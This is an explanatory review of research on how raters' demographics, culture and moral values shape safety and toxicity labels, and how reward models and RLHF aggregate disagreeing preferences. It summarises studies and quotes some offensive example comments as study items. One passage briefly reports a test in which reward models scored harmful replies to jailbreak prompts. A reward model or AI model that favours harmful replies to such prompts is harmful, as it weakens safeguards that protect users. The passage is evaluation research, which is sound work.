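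Participants with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in participants' average ratings. The rater's own race mattered much less. Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59, a difference that accounts for about 1% of the variation. That share would have been only about 2% even if half of the participants had been Black.

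Participants with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Black and white participants' ratings did not differ significantly, though only about 83 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearwords or slurs. Conservative raters again found the African American English posts more racist, and also more offensive. The rater's race again made no significant difference.

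These results suggest that hiring more Black raters might not do much to stop a classifier from flagging this dialect. Selecting raters by their beliefs might not help much either when the correlation is below 0.1. Sap and colleagues suggest including raters who speak the dialect or who understand that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic.

Which attitude matters also depends on the content. For the posts with swearwords, traditional values were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25, and the ratings of racism were not associated with any of the attitudes.

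### Groups whose members agree with one another

Two groups can flag equally many comments and still disagree about which ones are toxic. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, therefore compared how well members of a group agree with one another and how well they agree with everyone else. They call the result the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and other raters

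The numerator is Krippendorff's alpha, and the denominator is a version of alpha that compares only raters from different groups. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. To test whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often the reshuffled groups gave as extreme a result.

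They first applied the index to the safety ratings in the smaller part of DICES. No age group and neither gender had an index significantly different from 1, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with other raters, which gives an index of 1.26. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with other raters (0.134), which gives an index of 0.54. White women also had an index below 1, and treating white men and women as one group had hidden both patterns.

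But there were only nine white men and nine Asian women. The researchers also tested many groups, so some extreme results were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, only the index for white men remained significant.

They also analysed D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries by Davani and colleagues. Here region mattered on its own, and six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest, at 1.36. Some smaller groups had a much higher index. It was 2.23 for people over 50 in China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, but their alpha among themselves was only 0.137. Their index was high because they agreed even less with everyone else. In both datasets, no group with a statistically significant result had an alpha above 0.24, so most of the disagreement remains even among people with the same demographic profile.

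### Moral values in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues tried to explain why ratings in D3 differ between regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the East Asian group to 1.19 in Arab countries. Individual countries differed more, with participants in China averaging below 0.6 and those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaging above 1.2.

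After rating the comments, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 36 statements give each person a score from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns, including loyalty, equality and respect for authority. Davani and colleagues tested whether the regions differed on each concern and whether that concern predicted people's ratings. Two concerns explained part of the regional differences: Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

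A person's values might matter only because they reflect the norms of their country. To check this, the researchers split each person's score in two:

person's Care score = country's average + person's difference from that average

Raters who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. The country averages had no significant effect, and Davani and colleagues concluded that individual values matter more than national norms.

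The evidence for that comparison is limited because 21 countries are too few to estimate the effect of a country's average Care score precisely. The estimate was 0.27 per point, larger than the individual effect, so the data don't rule out a substantial effect of national norms.

Davani and colleagues also estimated that individual differences explain 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Those individual differences include moral values, but also habits such as using the high end of any scale and consistent misunderstandings of the question.

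### Separating the comment, the rater and the group

A fair estimate of group differences has to account for how strict or lenient individual raters are. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens recruited 262 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, as part of a larger dataset called POPQUORN. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

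Their statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others. If one 62-year-old is unusually strict, the model treats that person's 50 high ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about people in their early sixties.

A multilevel model avoids this by estimating several sources of variation at once:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + βGᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

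Hᵢⱼ is the rating that rater i gives item j, and β₀ is the overall average. Gᵢ records the rater's groups, such as age band or cultural region, and β is how much each group raises or lowers ratings. uᵢ is how strict the rater is compared with others in the same groups, and vⱼ is how harmful the item generally seems. εᵢⱼ is the remaining variation, including slips and a rater's particular reaction to an item.

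The spread of uᵢ is the rater variance. A researcher can fit the model without the groups, then with them, and see how much the rater variance falls. If it fell to zero, group membership would fully explain why some raters are stricter than others.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted this model to D3 in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Comments and their topics accounted for a variance of 0.43, raters' general strictness accounted for another 0.43, and the leftover variance was 1.11. Strictness therefore makes up about 22% of the total. Davani and colleagues' figure was 39.5%, so the share depends on how a model divides up the variation.

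These figures also give a rough check on POPQUORN. If its raters differ from one another as much as those in D3, a model with a rater term would give margins of error nearly four times as wide. None of the differences Pei and Jurgens found between groups' offensiveness ratings would then be statistically significant. The differences might still be real, but 262 people are probably too few to establish them.

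### What eight datasets show

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the demographics of their raters and some information about where the raters came from, and found only eight. One was DIVE, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built to study how people judge AI-generated images (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025). For DIVE, 636 people rated images generated from 1,000 prompts, with about 32 people judging each image.

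Saakyan and colleagues represented culture with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which two political scientists drew from the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The map groups countries with similar positions and histories into cultural zones, even if the countries aren't neighbours. For example, the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

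The table shows how much the rater variance fell when Saakyan and colleagues added either demographics or cultural zone to the model. Demographics were age and gender, plus ethnicity where a dataset recorded it.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Fall from demographics | Fall from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
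| PRISM | Safety of chatbot replies | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES, larger part | Safety of chatbot replies | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic comments | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | Seriousness of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The average fall was 5.2% for demographics and 5.1% for cultural zone, but the cultural zone figure would be 3.2% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from different cultures judged different images, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from the images.

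Culture and demographics overlap, since ethnicity is related to where people come from. But when Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics, rater variance fell by another 4.6% on average, and the improvement was significant in six of the eight datasets. One exception was DIVE, where cultural zone added nothing once the model included age, gender and ethnicity. Its raters were born in some 50 countries but lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

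Opposite differences can also cancel out in an overall average. In D3, women and men gave almost identical ratings on average. But women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did in the English-speaking zone, and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that gender doesn't affect ratings. D3 was the only dataset in which the effects of demographics clearly differed between cultures. It was also the largest, and the only one that balanced gender and age within each zone, so researchers may have been unable to detect such differences in the other datasets.

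### Comments that only one culture finds harmful

Saakyan and colleagues also asked how often an item's label would change without one culture's raters. They divided the Inglehart–Welzel map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe.

They can't simply count votes, because a quadrant may have only a few raters for an item. They start by treating every possible share of objectors in the quadrant, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If k of n raters then call the item unsafe, the updated estimate of that share, θ, follows a Beta distribution:

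θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

From this they calculate H, the probability that θ is above one half, so that most people in the quadrant would object. The sensitivity score for a quadrant is the probability that its majority would object and no other quadrant's majority would:

S = H × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × …

H₁, H₂ and so on belong to the other quadrants. A quadrant is included only if at least three of its raters rated the item and they are not all of the same gender or age group (or, in some datasets, ethnicity). Items with a score above 0.5 for one quadrant count as culturally sensitive.

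One comment in D3 called something disgusting and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found the comment harmful, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

For the secular quadrant, k is 0 and n is 8, so the probability that a majority would object is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. For the traditional quadrant, k and n are both 5, and the probability is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984. If no other quadrant counts, the score for the traditional quadrant is

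S = 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

If a third quadrant had also counted and its raters had split evenly, its H would be 0.5. The score would then halve to 0.49, and the comment would no longer qualify.

Across the six datasets with enough overlapping ratings for this analysis, an average of about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. The share was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3 and 3.0% in Severity. It was also 11.1% in NLPositionality, but that was one item out of nine. The average fell to 3.4% when Saakyan and colleagues required a score above 0.7, and to 0.4% at 0.9. Few items are therefore as clear as the comment about the Church.

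Some of the 10% must be due to chance. Suppose two quadrants hold the same views, 40% of the people in each would call an item unsafe, and three people from each rate it. About one such item in five would still score above 0.5, because two objections out of three in one quadrant and none in the other are enough. More raters per quadrant would make this less likely. Reshuffling the raters between quadrants, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with their groups, would show how many of the sensitive items could arise by chance.

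The 10% adds together the items from all the quadrants, so a developer without enough cultural diversity among its raters would usually miss less unsafe content than Saakyan and colleagues say. In D3, a pool with no one from the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 6.5% of items. A pool with no one from the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 0.3%, though far fewer comments in D3 had enough raters from that quadrant.

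Adding the missing raters may not change the label. Five of the 13 raters objected to the comment about the Church, so a majority vote over both quadrants would still mark it safe. The developer would also have to look at each quadrant's labels separately.

### How small differences change many labels

Culture can explain about 5% of the rater variance and still change the majority's answer on a noticeable share of items. In D3, people in the traditional, survival quadrant rated comments 0.27 points higher on average than people in the secular, self-expression quadrant. That gap is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about 1.24 points. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve and one person from each quadrant rates the same comment, the person from the stricter quadrant will give the higher rating only about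 56% of the time.

When many people from each quadrant rate a comment, their individual differences largely cancel out, but the 0.27-point shift between the quadrants remains. If 45% of people in the more lenient quadrant would call a comment unsafe, then on the same assumption about 54% of people in the stricter quadrant would, which changes the majority's answer from safe to unsafe.

Majority votes in the secular, self-expression quadrant would probably label 48% of the comments in D3 unsafe, compared with 60% in the traditional, survival quadrant. The division into quadrants explains only 5.5% of the variance between raters, or about 1% of all the variation in ratings. Such a small effect can change many majority labels because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that were likely to cause disagreement, so D3 has many that about half of raters call unsafe. In ordinary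 chatbot traffic, where most replies are plainly harmless, a shift of the same size would change far fewer labels.

The variance figures also leave out some cultural differences, because the model only estimates whether a group is stricter across all items. It can't detect a group that is stricter about one subject and more lenient about another. One comment in CREHate praised Uganda for resisting "violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters found it harmful, compared with only one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. In D3, nobody from the secular, self-expression quadrant had objected to the comment about the Church. If a quadrant objects more than others to attacks on gay people and less to attacks on religion, its average strictness may be close to theirs. The model would treat most of that pattern as leftover variation, but the sensitivity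 score can detect it because it is calculated separately for each item.

### Are demographics a usable proxy?

Researchers disagree about whether to use demographics to find missing points of view. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints" on the safety of generated images, and report significant differences between groups that varied with context. Saakyan and colleagues accept that a rater's moral values or past behaviour predict labels better than demographics do, but argue that this information is expensive to collect at scale. They recommend recruiting across cultural quadrants as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. A developer that doesn't know where its raters live or were born can't tell whether nearly all of them come from one part of the world.

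Davani and colleagues object to treating demographic categories as if they explained people's judgments. People from the same country hold different values, which a group average conceals. Inferring one person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Saakyan and colleagues themselves warn that others could use data on cultural differences to stereotype people in this way.

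*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also gives direct evidence that information about individuals predicts their judgments better than demographic group does. It tested adapting Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to its users by adjusting the score at which a comment counts as toxic. Setting this cut-off separately for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for setting it by demographic group.

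However, a personal cut-off uses the person's own earlier ratings, so it can't help a developer decide whom to recruit. Values can be measured before the rating starts, but the ones researchers have measured don't always predict much either. Even if people's Care scores in D3 had a standard deviation of one point around their country's average, a wide spread on a scale from 1 to 5, Care would account for only about 5% of the rater variance, roughly as much as cultural zone. Sap and colleagues got a much stronger result by matching a specific belief to posts about the same subject, but a developer screening many kinds of content may not know in advance which beliefs will matter.

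Demographics therefore seem useful as a rough check on who is missing from a rater pool, but they can't replace asking raters about their attitudes. That may not take many questions. In their second study, Sap and colleagues reduced each attitude scale to a single question and still found that racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts. Their questions were designed for Americans, though, and might not work as well elsewhere.

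Collecting both kinds of information would let a developer check whether a pool of raters that looks diverse also has diverse opinions. For example, Sap and colleagues recruited for racial and political diversity, but 59% of the participants in their larger study were liberal and 29% conservative. A developer who wants to know whether older people object to the password joke would also need to ask a fair number of them, because one 61-year-old's answer is weak evidence of what the others think.

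## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree?

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns roughly what share of raters prefer one output to another. It doesn't learn how strongly they prefer it, or whether the dissenters hold firm views or were nearly indifferent. When a developer then trains a language model to get high scores from the reward model, the language model can end up giving the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when that majority is modest.

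### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a score, r, and converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring either of two outputs with equal scores, and a 73% chance of preferring one that scores 1 point higher than the other. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. Under that assumption, a rater who picks the lower-scoring output appears to have made a random error.

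Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small if the model gave the rater's choice a high probability. If a share p of raters prefer A, the average loss over many comparisons of A and B is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

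d = log(p / (1 − p))

The fitted score gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. A 60/40 split gives a gap of log(1.5), or about 0.41.

Two different populations could produce that gap. In one, 60% of raters would pick A every time and 40% would pick B every time. In the other, every rater is undecided and picks A 60% of the time. Both supply the same mix of labels, so the reward model learns the same scores. Soft labels don't help, because a label of "60% preferred A" leads to the same loss as the individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes the same criticism of soft labels, that disagreement only shrinks the gap between the scores and the model has no separate way to represent it.

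Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the reward gap between two outputs. If 70% of raters prefer output A, about 78% of three-person panels will have a majority for A, and the gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29.

### A mild majority and a badly hurt minority

Suppose a user asks for a joke about old people. Output A is a joke about a grandfather's dementia, and output B is the password joke. If 70% of raters find A slightly funnier and 30% find it seriously harmful, the reward model scores A log(7/3), or about 0.85, above B.

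If a slightly funnier joke is worth 1 to a rater and the harm is worth −10, A is worse than B by an average of 2.3 per rater. If the harm is worth only −1, A is better by 0.4. Raters make the same comparisons in both cases, so the reward model prefers A either way.

### How 70% becomes 99.98%

In the next stage of training, the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. The model maximises

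average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With only two possible outputs, let q be the probability that the trained model picks A, and q₀ the probability that the starting model did. The objective is then

q × d − λ × [q log(q / q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

up to a constant. Setting its slope to zero gives the best achievable odds of picking A:

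q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp(d / λ)

Since d is the logarithm of the raters' odds, exp(d / λ) is those odds raised to the power 1/λ, which is the tenth power when λ = 0.1. For the dementia joke, (7/3)¹⁰ is about 4,784, so a model that initially told the joke half the time ends up telling it about 99.98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | How often the trained model picks A |
|---|---|---|
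| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | over 99.99% |

The original model's starting odds make little difference here. If it had picked the dementia joke only 1% of the time, the trained model would still pick it about 98% of the time. With λ = 1 and even starting odds, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split exactly, but it would also stay much closer to the original model in every other respect.

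In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that it can happen even when the reward model's scores represent the raters' preferences perfectly. The KL penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, not towards the raters' split, and without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't fully remove the bias because the model is still being trained towards the wrong target.

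Near-unanimity isn't always a fault, though. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's answer will satisfy 70% of them, while a model that gives each answer in proportion to its support will satisfy only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer may also want its chatbot to treat similar requests consistently. The more serious problem is that the training data can't show when the majority's preferred answer is only slightly better for them but much worse for everyone else.

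### With more than two outputs, the scores follow a voting rule

The exact formula for the score gap applies to two outputs. With three or more, a single set of scores has to fit every pair, and often it can't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the rater is, the rater's mood and the question the rater was answering.

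Their main theorem is that the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average chance of being preferred to another output. This holds if comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the reward model is flexible enough to give each output any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

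| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If C weren't in the data, A would win. So pooling doesn't always favour the majority, and the result depends on which other outputs the developer included. In this case the Borda count arguably picks a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last.

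Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The Borda count also ignores how strong each rater's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an output's count is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. A reply that a rater ranks last therefore counts the same whether the rater finds it appalling or only slightly worse than the others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but some students never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to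 extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, because it would be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme views decide.

Better algorithms can't solve this completely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method that sees only comparisons can always rank outputs by their average value to raters, even with unlimited data. In the dementia joke example, the correct ranking depends on whether the harm is worth −10 or −1, but the comparisons are the same either way.

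They also tested how hidden context affects safety. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful of two replies and others chose the more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on both halves. Each model then scored a safe and a harmful reply to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined one in 25.1%. Merging two standards into one score can therefore weaken a safeguard that half of the raters supported, although the harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

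### Groups of unequal size

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied a single reward model trained on raters from distinct groups. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the pool and 90% of its members prefer output A to output B, compared with 30% of everyone else. The pooled share preferring A is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, so B gets the higher score. That share is 12 points from the larger group's and 48 points from the smaller group's.

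They turn this into a lower bound on the difference between the pooled reward model's parameters, φ, and the parameters φᵤ that would fit group u alone:

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D

Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the pool, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. D limits the size of the numerical features that describe each output. The bound assumes that scores are a weighted sum of those features and that ε is positive. A second theorem shows that the language model trained on the pooled scores must also fall short of the best model for that group, by an amount that increases with ε and 1 − ηᵤ.

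Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it shows only that one model can't be ideal for groups that want different things. To measure how large the loss is in practice, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 70% accuracy and the second's with 67%. Accuracy for the first group fell to 49% when the second was twice as large and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the second group rose only to 72%.

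Age, gender, ethnicity and culture explain little of the variation between real raters, so a real demographic minority usually won't be as distinctive as GPT-4's simulated one. The theorem applies more naturally to people who share an opinion, such as the 30% who object to the dementia joke, whatever their backgrounds.

### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations, of

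highest average utility any permitted model could achieve / average utility the trained model achieves

Utility here is how much a person values an output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 2 means people could get half the utility they might have had.

The results below assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and picks output x over output y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). Here u is the person's utility for an output, and β measures how reliably their choices follow their utilities. If a person would pick their least favourite output over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The results also assume unlimited comparisons and consider one prompt at a time.

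Under these assumptions, comparisons contain some information about how strong a preference is, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. With β = 4.6, someone who values A 0.1 above B picks A 61% of the time, and someone who values it 1.0 above B picks A 99% of the time. But a preference ten times as strong moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%, so strong preferences still get too little weight.

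A population based on the one in their proof shows the effect. About 19% of people get a utility of 1 from output A and nothing from any other output. The remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison splits 50/50, so a method that uses only one comparison per person can't distinguish A from the rest, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and every other output's is 0.08.

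Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person provides one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.34 for β = 4.6. They compared standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix beats on average.

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | With a KL limit |
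|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard RLHF | above 2.34, at most about 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't improve the lower bound for either method. RLHF does badly under a KL limit when raters mostly compare outputs that the trained model will rarely produce. The reward scores fit those common comparisons at the expense of rarer ones, so the trained model may have to choose between two outputs whose scores are in the wrong order. If the developer picks the pairs in certain correlated ways, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

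These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable for one. They don't know how badly RLHF can do when the compared outputs come from the starting model, which is a more natural set-up. Distortion also concerns only average utility. In the dementia example, if the joke harmed 10% of raters instead of 30% and the harm was worth −8, the joke would have a higher average utility than the alternative, so even a method with no distortion would choose it.

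### What trained models do with disputed items

In tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models left a similar gap between the two responses' scores whether raters disagreed or agreed about the pair. This held even when the models were trained on every rater's label, which in theory should make the gap smaller for disputed pairs. In one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap was 1.57 for pairs with a clear agreed winner and 1.22 for disputed pairs. Where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, larger than for disputed pairs in general.

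A likely reason for the mismatch with theory is that the formula assumes many votes on the same pair, while a real reward model has to score pairs it has never seen. It can predict a small gap only if something in the text indicates that people will disagree. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) claims that a pooled reward model can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is close to true in practice, although it is wrong for the idealised model, in which full agreement produces a large gap and an even split produces none.

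Majority votes also affect classifiers of social media posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

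Raters also highlighted the words that led to their choice. In 58% of the pairs of raters who gave different labels to these borderline posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they read the post in a similar way but applied different thresholds, though with three raters per post the researchers can't rule out mistakes.

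Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority votes and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 71% |
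| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

They conclude that no change in training can correct an unreliable label, and that developers should collect labels differently. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. A two-to-one vote among three people could easily have gone the other way with different raters, so even an excellent classifier would often miss the recorded answer. The test also doesn't count it as a success when a classifier correctly predicts the split. The confidence figures are more informative, because they show that training on majority votes made the classifier more confident on posts where the raters had disagreed.

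Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models become overconfident in the same way, but they did not test any reward models. Their experiments covered one boundary in one dataset with one family of models.

### When averaging does no harm

A developer could reply that raters agree about most outputs that matter for safety. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with a bombing, and a single score can represent that view well. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In MultiPref, 87% of the judgments about which reply was less harmful were fully consistent, although raters often disagreed about which reply was better overall. But MultiPref allows ties, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the consistent judgments were ties. If most pairs contained two harmless replies, the 87% mainly shows that raters can recognise harmless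 text.

If every rater has the same favourite output, standard RLHF gives it the top score, because each rater is at least as likely to choose the favourite over any third output as to choose any other output over that third one. For Nash learning and similar methods, approximate agreement is enough. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the loss from pooling shrinks with the amount people would gain, on average, if each got their own favourite instead of the best shared choice. With β = 4.6 and unlimited data, the loss is at most 1.34 times that amount. For example, if personal favourites would add only 0.02 to average utility, the loss is no more than about 0.03.

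Raters don't need to agree, provided that their differences cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank outputs by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent between outputs and equally spread for each one, under a mild condition on the shape of their distribution. Ordinary slips and differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. Disagreement about the dementia joke doesn't, because people differ far more about it than about the password joke.

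Inconsistent ratings may not cancel out either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the more consistent half of raters judged content 13 points more harmful on a 0–100 scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore lowered the average harm rating, but it is unclear whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

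Averaging is thus fairly safe for plainly harmful and plainly harmless outputs, and for disputes in which nobody has much to lose. Even Gârbacea, who wants chatbots to adapt to each user's preferences, would keep a common set of safety limits. Averaging is risky for outputs that most people mildly like and some find seriously harmful. These may be rare, but a developer can't find them from the comparisons alone, because a 70/30 split over a cruel joke looks the same as a 70/30 split over the length of a reply.

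## How much does the choice of raters change the trained model?

In direct experiments, training on different groups' labels changed models' average scores by about 3 to 5 points out of 100. Scores for individual comments about those groups sometimes changed by 30 or 40 points. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. A reward model's leanings also depend on the language model it was built from, so they can't be attributed to its raters' opinions alone.

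### Three pools rating the same comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Raters in one pool identified as African American, raters in another as LGBTQ, and raters in a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were chosen to mention neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment.

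Neither identity pool was much stricter overall than the control pool. African American raters had 1.4 times the control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat, but they were slightly less likely to call one an insult, and their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from the control pool's. LGBTQ raters had 1.04 times the control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic.

For about 12% of comments, an identity pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point toxicity scale. About 71% of those comments mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with half of the comments on which the averages matched. Some of these gaps are due to chance, because each average came from only five raters. If 30% of the people in each pool would call a comment toxic and the rest would call it not toxic, the averages of five raters from each pool would still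 differ by at least one point about 8% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels. The table shows some of the comments about these groups that the classifiers scored most differently. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Comment | Control model | Model trained on the other pool |
|---|---|---|
| Supports gay marriage and denies that it is a sin | 0.52 | 0.12 (LGBTQ) |
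| Asks how gay people doing what is natural to them shows a failure to love God | 0.39 | 0.73 (LGBTQ) |
| Says sarcastically that all black people must agree with all rap lyrics | 0.56 | 0.25 (African American) |
| Quotes FBI homicide figures by race | 0.18 | 0.39 (African American) |

A website that removed comments scoring above 0.5 would delete the first comment if it used the control model, but keep it if it used the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels. The second comment seems to defend gay people, yet the LGBTQ model scored it as more toxic than the control model did, which doesn't look like an improvement.

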